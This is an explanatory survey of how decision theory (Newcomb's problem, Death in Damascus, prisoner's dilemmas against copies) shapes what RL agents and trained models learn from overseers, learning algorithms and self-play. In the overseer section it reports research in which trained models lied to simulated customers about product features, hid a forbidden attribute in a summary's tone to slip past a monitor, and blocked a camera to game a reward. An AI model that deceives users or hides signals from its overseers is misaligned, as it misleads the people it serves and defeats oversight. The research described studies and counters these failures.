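Oesterheld notes that real overseers may draw on both the act and the outcome. Suppose the overseer counts the money in a random fraction *q* of cases and scores the rest on the act alone. If the agent follows CDT and she uses EDT, one-boxing costs it 1,000 points when she checks and gains it 799,000 when she doesn't. It will take both boxes only if

1,000 · q > 799,000 · (1 − q)

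which means that she checks more than 99.875 percent of the time. If the agent follows EDT and she uses CDT, it one-boxes as long as she checks more than 0.125 percent of the time. So when the two theories conflict, the agent one-boxes at almost any rate of checking, because far more money depends on the prediction than on the second box. If the opaque box's prize were $2,500 instead of a million, both thresholds would be 50 percent.

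With the original payoffs and an overseer who checks some outcomes, a developer who wants the agent to two-box would need both the agent and the overseer to use CDT. If the developer wants it to one-box, it is usually enough for either of them to use EDT. For mixed cases, Oesterheld recommends aligning the two theories.

### What the proof assumes

The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. That decision can be a choice of policy, but Oesterheld doesn't analyse an agent that acts, receives a score and acts again, or explain how the agent learned its model. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies what certain learning algorithms do in such environments.

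Oesterheld also sets aside purely logical dependence between copies. Two copies of a program give the same output on the same input, so one copy's choice is evidence about the other's, even to a copy that has already read their shared source code. An ordinary causal graph can't represent this, because knowing the common cause would make the two choices independent. The proof carries over if the shared algorithm's output is added to the graph as a cause of both choices. Adding non-causal links instead would require a new formal version of CDT, and he expects his result to hold there but hasn't proved it. Without some such addition, the proof doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy.

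The assumption that the overseer knows whatever the agent knows can also fail. Suppose the agent has discovered that the predictor is a fraud who fills the box at random, but the overseer hasn't. If she scores the act alone by EDT, she still awards 900,000 points for one-boxing, and the agent gives up $1,000 that either theory would have told it to take. Christiano considers this requirement fairly modest. In his example on Arbital, one of two boxes holds a diamond, and the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence. But he leaves open whether people, even with AI assistants, could understand everything a very capable system understands.

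For trained systems, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent maximises its reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the resulting system may never consider what score it will get. Christiano remarks that agents selected for winning approval in tests need not seek it elsewhere, just as humans do not reliably maximise their reproductive success. A model might one-box only because training rewarded it for one-boxing. The overseer's theory would still have shaped that habit, but the proof does not show that the habit would extend to problems unlike the ones she scored.

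### The cost of scoring before the outcome

According to Oesterheld, developers who want to leave questions of decision theory to the overseer must have her assign rewards before she learns anything new about the world. He notes that this makes the rewards less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. For example, an overseer who has only read a business plan can judge it less accurately than one who has seen the accounts a year later.

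An agent can learn to produce these errors, so they need not be random. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise shoppers, using another language model to play the customer and rate the service. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero. A purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement counted as −1, and buying nothing as 0. In one example, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when neither did. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, the benefit rose during training and ended above zero.

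Scoring by outcomes can go wrong as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model summarise loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them from the summaries alone. They built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the summary with the reward for the later decision, taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which a monitor didn't catch. Under their alternative, MONA, each step earns only its own immediate reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The model then decided without using nationality. But the hidden signals returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a score for how well a frozen model completed the task from the summary.

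That experiment is about cheating and doesn't test decision theory, but as in Oesterheld's result, the overseer's judgement guided the agent only as long as actual results stayed out of the score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that leaving results out may reduce performance. They doubt that MONA could produce anything like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and that turned out to be brilliant, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend the method for today's systems.

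Performance may suffer more when the overseer is a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a small grid world from the same project, in which the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original project's released results, an agent trained with perfect approval did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced perfect approval with a learned classifier. In his best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original, so the short training, rather than the classifier, may account for much of the gap.

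### Which current methods resemble each case

Oesterheld doesn't sort existing training methods into his two cases, so any such matching is an inference.

Graders who judge an answer as written are closest to an overseer who sees only the act. Liang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, companies that train advice chatbots on user feedback collect ratings of the conversation, not of what happened as a result. When a model tells a user what it would do in Newcomb's problem, no one actually runs the problem, so a grader can score the answer only by her own view or by the developer's written principles. A reward model, a second network trained to predict graders' scores, would learn to favour the same answers. If 60 percent of graders prefer one-boxing and the rest prefer two-boxing just as strongly, one-boxing gets the higher average score, and an agent that maximises that score will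 one-box every time.

A developer could instead fit the reward model to records of past acts and their results. The average result for each act is an estimate of E[U | a], so the developer would have an evidential overseer without choosing one. The kitten case illustrates the drawback. People who visit doctors are sicker on average than people who don't, so a reward model fitted carelessly to health records could penalise advice to see a doctor.

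Liang and colleagues showed their raters simulated outcomes. In Oesterheld's terms, a score based on such an outcome still depends on the act alone, because a simulated result isn't an observation of what actually happened, though it resembles one. In a simulated Newcomb's problem, the programmer has to decide how to fill the box. If she draws its contents independently of the agent's choice, two-boxing scores 1,000 points more on average. If she makes the contents match the choice 90 percent of the time, one-boxing scores 799,000 more. By deciding this, she becomes the overseer whose decision theory prevails, even if she doesn't realize it.

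Rewards from checked outcomes, such as the profit from a trade or the value of a negotiated deal, are closest to Oesterheld's other case. For many checks, evidential and causal scores agree. For example, a program that marks a mathematical answer right or wrong gives the same mark whatever anyone predicted about the system. The scores can differ when two instances of one model bargain with each other and each is rewarded by the value of its deal, because each instance's choice is evidence about the other's.

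Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of methods between these extremes. At one end, the overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves a step if it would help her. At the other, she runs the whole episode in the real environment and bases her approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. As her scores come to depend more on real results, her decision theory should matter less and the agent's more. But Oesterheld's agent already follows CDT or EDT before it receives any reward, whereas a newly initialised network follows neither. When the score comes from real outcomes, the system's disposition therefore depends on how the optimizer updates its policy from those scores.

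## Learning when the environment predicts the learner

The parcel cart's optimizer worked well because the corridors' odds did not depend on the cart's habits. In a Newcomb-like problem, the reward for an act can also depend on how likely the learner was to choose it. In 2021, Bell and colleagues studied how standard learning algorithms behave in such problems. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the way these algorithms score acts favours two-boxing, although a learner that always one-boxed would earn twice as much.

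Their opening example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company randomly assigns each car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which day is which. Careful driving probably does better in this experiment, because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys. But if the company then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will learn this and start cutting in front of them, as people reportedly already do to timid self-driving cars. Journeys become longer than the experiment suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment missed these effects because it only measured careful driving by cars that other drivers expected to be aggressive some of the time.

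### Rewards that depend on the policy

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the action. Bell and colleagues let both depend on the learner's policy as well, and call the result a Newcomblike decision process. The environment may respond to the policy in any way, whereas most game theory assumes that other agents respond rationally.

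In their Newcomb example, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor knows the learner's probability *p* of one-boxing but not which act it will draw, and she fills the opaque box with probability *p*. The average rewards are

one-boxing: 10p
two-boxing: 5 + 10p

Two-boxing earns 5 more at every value of *p*. But the learner takes one box a fraction *p* of the time and both boxes the rest of the time, so the policy as a whole earns

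p · 10p + (1 − p) · (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which rises with *p*. A learner that always two-boxes earns 5, and one that always one-boxes earns 10.

A training process can therefore raise or lower *p*, depending on what it scores. Action-level learning scores single acts while treating the current policy as fixed, so it favours two-boxing and drives *p* towards 0. Policy-level selection scores whole policies by how well the agents that follow them do, and it drives *p* towards 1.

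### Q-learning and ratifiable policies

Q-learning is a widely used form of action-level learning. The learner stores a number Q(a) for each act, an estimate of the reward the act will bring. After taking an act and receiving a reward *r*, it moves that act's number part of the way towards *r*:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r

(In a problem with many situations, it stores a number for each act in each situation and adds to *r* a discounted estimate of later rewards.) A second rule turns these values into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest value, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it tries another. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. It chooses almost evenly when β is high and nearly always takes the act with the highest value when β is low. Designers usually lower ε or β during training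 so that the learner explores at first and then settles.

Suppose a softmax learner one-boxes 90 percent of the time. Its values approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes more often. Once it one-boxes only 10 percent of the time, the values are approaching 1 and 6. Both acts now pay much less, but two-boxing still pays 5 more. As long as the stored values keep up with changes in the policy, the learner keeps shifting toward two-boxing until it always two-boxes and earns 5.

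The main theorem of Bell and colleagues generalises this. Suppose that a learner ends up taking only its highest-valued acts, and that its values become accurate if its policy settles. Then any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy takes is best given that the learner follows that policy. If the policy sometimes took an inferior act, the learner's values would eventually reflect the difference and it would stop taking that act, so the policy would not have settled. Bell and colleagues also show that Q-learning and two of its close relatives meet the accuracy condition if the reward varies smoothly with the policy and the learner keeps exploring.

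One-boxing fails the test because, if the learner always one-boxes, the opaque box is always full, and taking both boxes would pay 15 instead of 10. Two-boxing passes because, if the learner always two-boxes, the opaque box is always empty, and taking it alone would pay nothing.

The idea of ratifiability comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best assuming one has made that decision. They have to explain how a decision differs from the act that carries it out. Reinforcement learning already has this distinction, since the policy can serve as the decision and the act is drawn from it. The theorem doesn't depend on whether rational choices must be ratifiable, which philosophers still dispute.

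The result depends on continued exploration. If the learner stops trying some acts, its values for them may stay wrong, and the theorem then guarantees only that the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this weaker condition. A learner that stopped two-boxing early, perhaps because the box was empty the few times it tried, could one-box forever. The cart that tried each corridor once could get stuck for the same reason, but here getting stuck would double the learner's earnings.

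### What a policy gradient leaves out

Bell and colleagues studied only learners that store values for acts, and left policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, for later work. Their Newcomb example is small enough to work by hand, though, and the parcel cart's optimizer is already a simple policy gradient. It adjusts the number θ that sets *p*. If the cart chooses between boxes instead of corridors and *p* is its chance of one-boxing, the average change in θ per round is

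α · p(1 − p) · [10p − (5 + 10p)] = −5α · p(1 − p)

so *p* falls. The factor p(1 − p) only reflects how θ sets *p*. In terms of *p* itself, the optimizer is following a slope of −5.

The true slope of 5 + 5p is +5. The optimizer's estimate is 10 too low because it omits the effect of *p* on the prediction. If *p* rises by 0.01, the learner forgoes the transparent box in one more round out of a hundred, which lowers the average reward per round by 0.05. But the predictor also fills the opaque box in one more round out of a hundred, which raises the average by 0.1. The optimizer misses this second effect because it credits each reward only to the act the learner drew.

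A programmer could restore the missing part if she recorded whether the box was full and knew that the predictor fills it with probability *p*. She would treat the prediction as if it were a second choice drawn from the same policy. After each round she would also add α·r·(1 − p) to θ if the box was full and subtract α·r·p if it was empty. A full box raises the reward by 10, so this adds 10α·p(1 − p) on average, and the total becomes

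−5α · p(1 − p) + 10α · p(1 − p) = +5α · p(1 − p)

The objective and the environment are the same as before, but the learner now drifts towards one-boxing. The correction works only because she knows exactly how the prediction depends on *p*. She could arrange that in a simulation, but she would rarely know it about customers or other drivers.

### When the predictor foresees the act itself

The predictor so far has known the learner's probabilities but not its draw. In most philosophers' versions of Newcomb's problem, she instead forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way that surprises her. Suppose she is right 90 percent of the time, whichever act the learner takes. Then

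one-boxing: 0.9 · 10 = 9
two-boxing: 5 + 0.1 · 10 = 6

Neither reward depends on *p* any more. As Bell and colleagues note, this is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the Q-learner that two-boxed before now learns to one-box. The simple policy gradient does too, since its slope is 9 − 6 = +3 and no longer leaves anything out. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected reward whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 75 percent.

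The reversal occurs because the same algorithm learns different things from exploration depending on what the predictor knows. When the predictor knows only the probabilities, a random draw sets the act independently of what is in the box, as in a randomised experiment. The learner therefore finds out what each act brings about with the contents held fixed, which is what CDT uses to evaluate acts. When the predictor foresees the draw, the act and the contents vary together even in the exploratory rounds, so the learner's records give the average reward that goes with each act, as EDT requires. Casper's claim that a system learning only from what it actually receives will learn to one-box is right for a predictor who foresees acts, but it doesn't extend to one who knows only the policy.

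For software, the difference could come down to one number. Programs usually draw pseudo-random numbers, which follow from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who runs a copy of the learner with the same seed can compute its act, whereas someone who runs the copy with a fresh seed gets only an independent draw from the same policy. If the predictor has the seed in a fraction *s* of rounds, one-boxing's advantage over two-boxing is

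5s − 5(1 − s) = 10s − 5

so the learner one-boxes if she has it more than half the time. Bell and colleagues consider the version without the seed more realistic for AI, because an AI can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can predict the probabilities. But a developer who builds a training simulation decides for herself whether the simulated predictor gets the seed, and she may think of it as a minor programming detail.

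An experiment with a predictor of fixed accuracy matched this arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) describes an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair a leaking oil well while somebody else decides about a second leak. Repairing lowers the robot's payoff by 1,000 whatever the prediction, but a prediction of "repair" raises it by 2,000, so repairing corresponds to one-boxing. This two-to-one ratio is the same as in Bell's payoffs and gives the same accuracy threshold of 75 percent. Two simple learners each played 10,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. One used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and the other kept a running average of the payoff for each act. Both learned to repair when accuracy was high and not to repair when it was low. Near 75 percent, the SARSA learner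 chose more or less at random.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem restricts which policies a learner can settle on, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will settle. *Death in Damascus*, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, shows how a learner can fail to do so. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. In Bell's version, Death picks each city with the same probability as the learner does, and the learner earns 10 for avoiding him and 0 for meeting him. If *p* is the probability of going to Aleppo, then going to Aleppo earns 10(1 − p) on average, staying in Damascus earns 10p, and the whole policy earns 20p(1 − p). The best policy is an even coin toss, which earns 5 on average and is also the only ratifiable policy. Action-level learning and policy-level selection therefore have the same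 target here. But an ε-greedy learner can't reach it because it always strongly favours one city, and it can't settle on any other policy because no other is ratifiable, so it never settles.

A softmax learner can mix its choices, so Bell and colleagues tested whether it finds the right mixture. They used an uneven version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is again the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They set the temperature at round *n* to n^(−k), so a larger *k* means faster cooling. At round 5,000, the temperature is about 0.08 if *k* is 0.3 and about 0.014 if *k* is 0.5.

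They counted a run as successful if the value of going to Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. (It would be about 6.7 under the right mixture and 5 if the learner always went to Aleppo.) They did 20,000 runs for each value of *k* that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve had an unexpected kink that kept reappearing. The learner found the mixture reliably when cooling was slow enough, and less often when it was faster. An engineer might choose a cooling schedule to save computing time, but in this problem it also affects whether the learner mixes its choices or gets stuck on one.

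Slow cooling doesn't always make a softmax learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, three acts are arranged in a fixed cycle, and each earns more when the learner is more likely to choose the next one. When all three acts have a probability above one quarter, each also earns a bonus proportional to its own probability. The only ratifiable policy chooses each act a third of the time. But near that policy, whichever act is slightly more likely gets a larger bonus, so the learner moves further away. There is a proof that the learner's policy almost surely never converges, however slowly it cools.

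That problem is artificial, but they suspect the same of a much simpler one, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. In five runs with a softmax learner and five with an ε-greedy one, they saw no sign of convergence, and the ε-greedy learners swung between moves in longer and longer cycles. They couldn't prove that this goes on forever.

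A learner that doesn't settle on a policy can still take each act with a stable long-run frequency. For learners that are nearly always greedy, Bell and colleagues proved that if several acts each keep a positive share of the rounds, each of those acts must earn the same reward when the learner always takes it. In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so only one of the two can keep a positive share. Their conditions don't determine which one, and it can be one-boxing.

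Suppose an ε-greedy learner explores in 1 percent of rounds and values one-boxing at about 10 and two-boxing at slightly less. It one-boxes nearly all the time, so the box is nearly always full. When it explores by two-boxing, it earns 15, which raises its value for two-boxing above 10. The learner then switches to two-boxing, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the learner earns only 5 in the next round. That lowers the value of two-boxing again, and the learner goes back to one-boxing. It ends up two-boxing in only about 2 percent of rounds and earns nearly 10 on average. If the same learner starts out two-boxing, however, it nearly always finds an empty box when it tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing and earns about 5. Two runs that differ only in their starting values could therefore produce opposite dispositions.

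### Doing what has worked before

That learner earned so much because its average for two-boxing combined rounds played under different policies. Averaging across policies in this way helps reconcile Bell's theorem with a seemingly conflicting earlier result. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers an agent that faces a series of Newcomb-like problems and repeats the acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that such an agent ends up following EDT, and calls the result trivial to prove. The average reward that followed an act estimates the quantity EDT uses to rank acts.

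Whether such records favour one-boxing depends on which rounds they cover. Suppose a developer has logs from two versions of a system that played Bell's Newcomb problem equally often. The first version one-boxed 90 percent of the time and the second 10 percent.

| | One-boxing earned | Two-boxing earned |
|---|---|---|
| First version (p = 0.9) | 9 | 14 |
| Second version (p = 0.1) | 1 | 6 |
| Both logs pooled | 8.2 | 6.8 |

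In each version's log, two-boxing earned 5 more. In the pooled logs, one-boxing earned 1.4 more, because the version whose box was usually full did most of the one-boxing. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A system trained to copy the act with the best average would learn to one-box from the pooled logs. It would learn to two-box if each record were labeled with its version and training compared acts within versions.

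Once a learner's policy has nearly stopped changing, its recent records resemble a single version's log because they all come from nearly the same policy. Its values then favour two-boxing, as Bell's theorem requires. Bell and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their result differs from Oesterheld's and from an evolutionary model by Albert and Heiner. In both of those, the learner assigns a value to whatever it chooses, which may be a whole policy, while Bell's learners choose a policy but assign values to acts.

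### Scoring whole policies

A developer can avoid the problem by having the learner score policies directly. If it plays many rounds with *p* set to 0, then to 0.5 and then to 1, it earns averages of 5, 7.5 and 10, so it keeps *p* = 1. The learner doesn't need a theory of prediction, only a long enough trial of each policy. This takes a great deal of computation when a policy has millions of adjustable numbers instead of one. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict how well a policy will do from a description of it. These would in principle avoid the failures they found, but they say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

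The predictor must also respond to each policy as the developer tests it. Suppose she studied the system last month, when *p* was 0.5, and now fills the box half the time regardless of which policy is being tested. One-boxing then earns 5 and two-boxing earns 10, so a policy that one-boxes with probability *p* earns 10 − 5*p*. The developer still scores whole policies, but selects the one that always two-boxes.

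Researchers in performative reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, have run into a similar difficulty. They study policies that change their own environment once deployed. A common approach is to deploy a policy, observe how the environment responds, retrain with that response held fixed, and repeat until the policy stops changing. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the resulting policies stable but suboptimal, and says that earlier work in the field had pursued only these. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. If a deployed system always one-boxes, the logs show a full box, and if retraining treats the box as full regardless, the best response is to take both. After the next deployment the box is empty. Taking both is still the best response, so retraining stops there, with a payoff of 5 instead of the 10 from one-boxing.

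Another approach is to give the agent information about its own behaviour. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. They argue that to perform well, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever the environment's responses depend on, which here includes the agent's own hypothetical choices. Bell's learners, by contrast, store a value for each act but no record of how the rewards would change if their policy changed.

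### Infra-Bayesian agents

A more ambitious design gives the agent a model of how its whole policy affects the outcome. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision and learning for agents whose environment is too complex for them to describe exactly, partly because it may contain others who predict them. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working reinforcement learning agent based on this theory. The agent is built for simple problems with a single situation and finitely many outcomes.

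An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. The infra-Bayesian agent does this too when it has grounds for the probabilities. When it has none, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty, it keeps a set of hypotheses without weights and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them predicts. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset *b*, and it gives a reward function *f* the value

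λ · E_μ[f] + b

The agent finds the lowest such value for each candidate policy and adopts the policy whose lowest value is highest. The candidates may include randomised policies.

When an infra-Bayesian agent observes something, it adds to the offset what it would have earned in the possibilities that the observation ruled out, whereas a Bayesian agent discards those possibilities. This keeps the plan the infra-Bayesian agent preferred beforehand consistent with what it prefers afterwards. An updateless agent reasons similarly, since it also keeps counting outcomes that it now knows won't happen.

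The paper first checks that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when all its uncertainty has probabilities attached. It then tests the agent on a choice between two arms, one that gave a reward 70 percent of the time and one that did so 30 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1 percent were had a median total loss of about 610 relative to the best possible policy, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right starting beliefs did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median loss of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

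For Newcomb's problem, Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their predictor reads the policy, and with accuracy *c* she predicts one-boxing with probability (2c − 1)p + (1 − c). At *c* = 1 that is simply *p*, as in Bell's version, and at *c* = 0.5 it is a coin toss. The policy as a whole earns

10 · [(2c − 1)p + (1 − c)] + (1 − p)

which has a slope of 10(2c − 1) − 1 in *p*. The slope is positive whenever *c* exceeds 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, and its rewards, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the best possible. It also found the best policies in *Death in Damascus*, including the uneven version.

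Aryal and colleagues' agent one-boxed because it compared whole policies using a correct formula for the prediction. An ordinary expected-value calculation with the same formula gives the same answer, although they present the result as a success where classical decision theories fail. They gave the agent both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn in this setting. Judging policies by their worst case made no difference, because there was no uncertainty left. Bell's learners had to find out from their rewards alone what each choice was worth, but Aryal and colleagues didn't test whether their agent could discover from experience that the predictor was reading its policy.

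## Learning alongside copies and across training rounds

The policy gradient trained two-boxing in Bell's Newcomb problem because it left out the learner's effect on the prediction, which a programmer rarely knows exactly. If the other party is a copy of the learner, the programmer knows how it will respond, because any update to the learner's policy changes the copy's in the same way. She can include that change in the gradient or leave it out, and in a prisoner's dilemma this choice can determine whether training produces cooperation or defection.

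### Two slopes for one dilemma

Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Let *p* be the learner's probability of cooperating and *q* its partner's. The learner's average payoff is

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

An optimizer that treats *q* as fixed finds that this payoff changes with *p* at the rate

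−1 − q

This fixed-partner slope is negative whatever the partner does, so training lowers *p* until the learner always defects. If the partner learns in the same way, both end up with a payoff of 1.

If the partner shares the learner's parameters, *q* always equals *p*. The payoff is then 1 + 3p − p², and its slope is

3 − 2p

This joint slope is positive for every *p* from 0 to 1, so training raises *p* until both copies always cooperate and get 3 each.

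The slopes differ by 4 − p, the rate at which the learner's payoff rises as its partner becomes more cooperative. At *p* = 0.5, raising *p* by 0.01 lowers the learner's payoff by about 0.015 through its own acts and raises it by about 0.035 through the copy's. The fixed-partner slope leads to the choice CDT recommends against a copy, and the joint slope leads to the choice EDT and FDT recommend.

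### What self-play counts

In self-play, a system trains by playing against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it for games such as chess, where one policy plays both sides and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such zero-sum games, if nothing is hidden from the players, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing her own while the others' stay fixed. In other games it may cycle instead. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

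The usual way of training a network shared by two players doesn't use the joint slope. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) studied simulations in which many agents share a network. The standard method treats each agent's acts and rewards as a separate record, and adjusts the probability of each act according to the reward that the same agent received. They proved that, on average, this update improves the reward of one randomly chosen agent while the others stay on the current policy. In the dilemma above, that gives a slope of −1 − p. Each update makes both copies slightly more likely to defect, and the next update again treats the partner as fixed, so the copies drift into mutual defection even though *q* equals *p* throughout.

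*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses an update that follows the joint slope. It uses one player's reward to adjust the probabilities of both players' acts, which takes one extra term in the code. The learner's own acts contribute −1 − p and the copy's acts contribute 4 − p, which add up to 3 − 2p.

They also prove that in symmetric games this update is equivalent to reward sharing, in which each player's acts earn the sum of both rewards. In the dilemma, the sum is

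2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq

Its slope in *p* with *q* fixed is 3 − 2q, which equals 3 − 2p when the players are copies. In a zero-sum game such as chess, the two players' rewards always cancel, so an update that follows the joint slope changes nothing. An engineer who adapts self-play code from a chess program will therefore probably end up using the fixed-partner slope.

Some methods hold the partner fixed explicitly. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) has infinitely many players share parameters, and uses a gradient that varies one player's strategy while holding the rest fixed. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a language model played the seeker or the hider in a two-player game against a frozen copy of itself. One training run had three stages of 75 updates each, and the opponent at each stage was the model from the end of the previous stage. A frozen copy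 can't respond to an update, so in a prisoner's dilemma this schedule would train each new version to defect.

For the dilemma above, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Training arrangement | Slope in *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learners, each credited with its own reward | −1 − q | defection |
| Learner against a frozen copy | −1 − q | defection |
| Shared network, each act credited with that player's reward | −1 − p | defection |
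| Shared network, one player's reward credited to both players' acts | 3 − 2p | cooperation |
| Shared network, each act credited with both rewards | 3 − 2p | cooperation |

The table assumes simple policy gradients and a single round. Other methods that use a shared network can also fail to produce cooperation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that share one deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values a simple Q-learner would store. Cooperation broke down in a changing version of the prisoner's dilemma. The paper links this failure to how the network represented the agents' situations, and finds that redesigning the information each agent receives can reduce the failure.

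### Whose reward counts

Summing the rewards can produce cooperation even when the players share nothing and their choices are unconnected. Meyer and colleagues showed this in 2016 with a second version of their underwater repair problem. Repairing still lowers a robot's own payoff by 1,000, but it now raises a second robot's payoff by 2,000, which makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma. The same two simple learners played against a partner that repaired with a fixed probability. They learned to repair when they received the sum of the two payoffs, but not when they received only their own.

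A developer who sums the rewards may have changed what the system aims at without changing how it reasons about copies. Suppose she trains one system on the summed reward, and it learns to seek high payoffs for both players. She trains another with the joint slope, and it learns to seek only its own payoff while taking into account that copies act alike. Both cooperate with a copy. But against a stranger who is certain to defect, the first system cooperates, because that gives a total payoff of 5 instead of 2, and the second defects, because that gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The proof by Aghajohari and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it is about the update when a system plays against itself. Training only against copies gives no information about how to treat strangers, so it doesn't determine which of these systems a developer gets.

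Aghajohari and colleagues want agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them, so they combine self-play with training against a "detective", a second network that learns to respond to the agent's policy in ways that maximize its own reward. They say that an agent trained only against detectives tends to rely on them to tolerate some defection, and may then fail to cooperate with a copy of itself. They added the self-play term to correct this.

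### Copies that meet repeatedly

In much of the recent research on cooperation between learning agents, the players meet many times and remember earlier rounds. This gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate, because defecting now can cause the partner to defect later. Simple learners often don't learn this. Aghajohari and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning agents typically end up defecting unconditionally even in the repeated game.

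Other training arrangements do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained partly against other learners and partly against a range of simple fixed strategies learned to cooperate in the repeated dilemma. According to the paper, varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is facing during a game and adapt. A second agent can then learn to extort the first by playing so that the first agent's best response favours the second. When two extorters meet, each pressures the other into cooperating more. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reports a learned method, DUOS, whose training population included 40 percent self-play. DUOS cooperated with copies of itself and with versions from other training runs, but it made simple learners more cooperative and then exploited them.

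The word "self-play" is also ambiguous in this literature. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to mean that all the agents run the same learning algorithm. Its agents learn to use reputations in a donation game, where a player can give up 0.3 so that another gains 0.5. After 30,000 steps on one type of network, the average cooperation ratio was 0.726 with 10 agents, 0.398 with 30 and 0.336 with 60.

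Players in these games may cooperate only because their acts affect what other players do later, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they would act in a single round against a copy. A better test is a one-off game in which nobody can retaliate and only the partner's similarity varies. Researchers have begun to test language models this way, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate.

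### Copies that never meet, and copies that share a seed

A system may also train only with people and fixed programs and never meet a copy of itself. No update then concerns copies directly, so its behaviour towards them depends on how it generalises from other partners. The developer may have had no view on copies, and may have run one instance at a time only because it was cheaper.

If copies do meet, the random numbers they use can matter as much as the update. The fixed-partner slope assumes that each copy draws its act independently. Suppose instead that both copies receive the same input and start from the same seed in a fraction *s* of rounds. In those rounds they always act alike, so cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Averaged over all rounds, cooperating then earns more than defecting by

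2s − (1 − s)(1 + p)

The standard update, which credits each act with that player's own reward, follows this difference. If *s* is below one third, the learner drifts to defection. If *s* is above one half, it drifts to cooperation. Between those values it settles on a mixture. At *s* = 0.4, for example, it cooperates one third of the time. A developer who gives both copies the same seed for reproducibility could therefore reverse the disposition she gets. The reason is the same as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has the seed.

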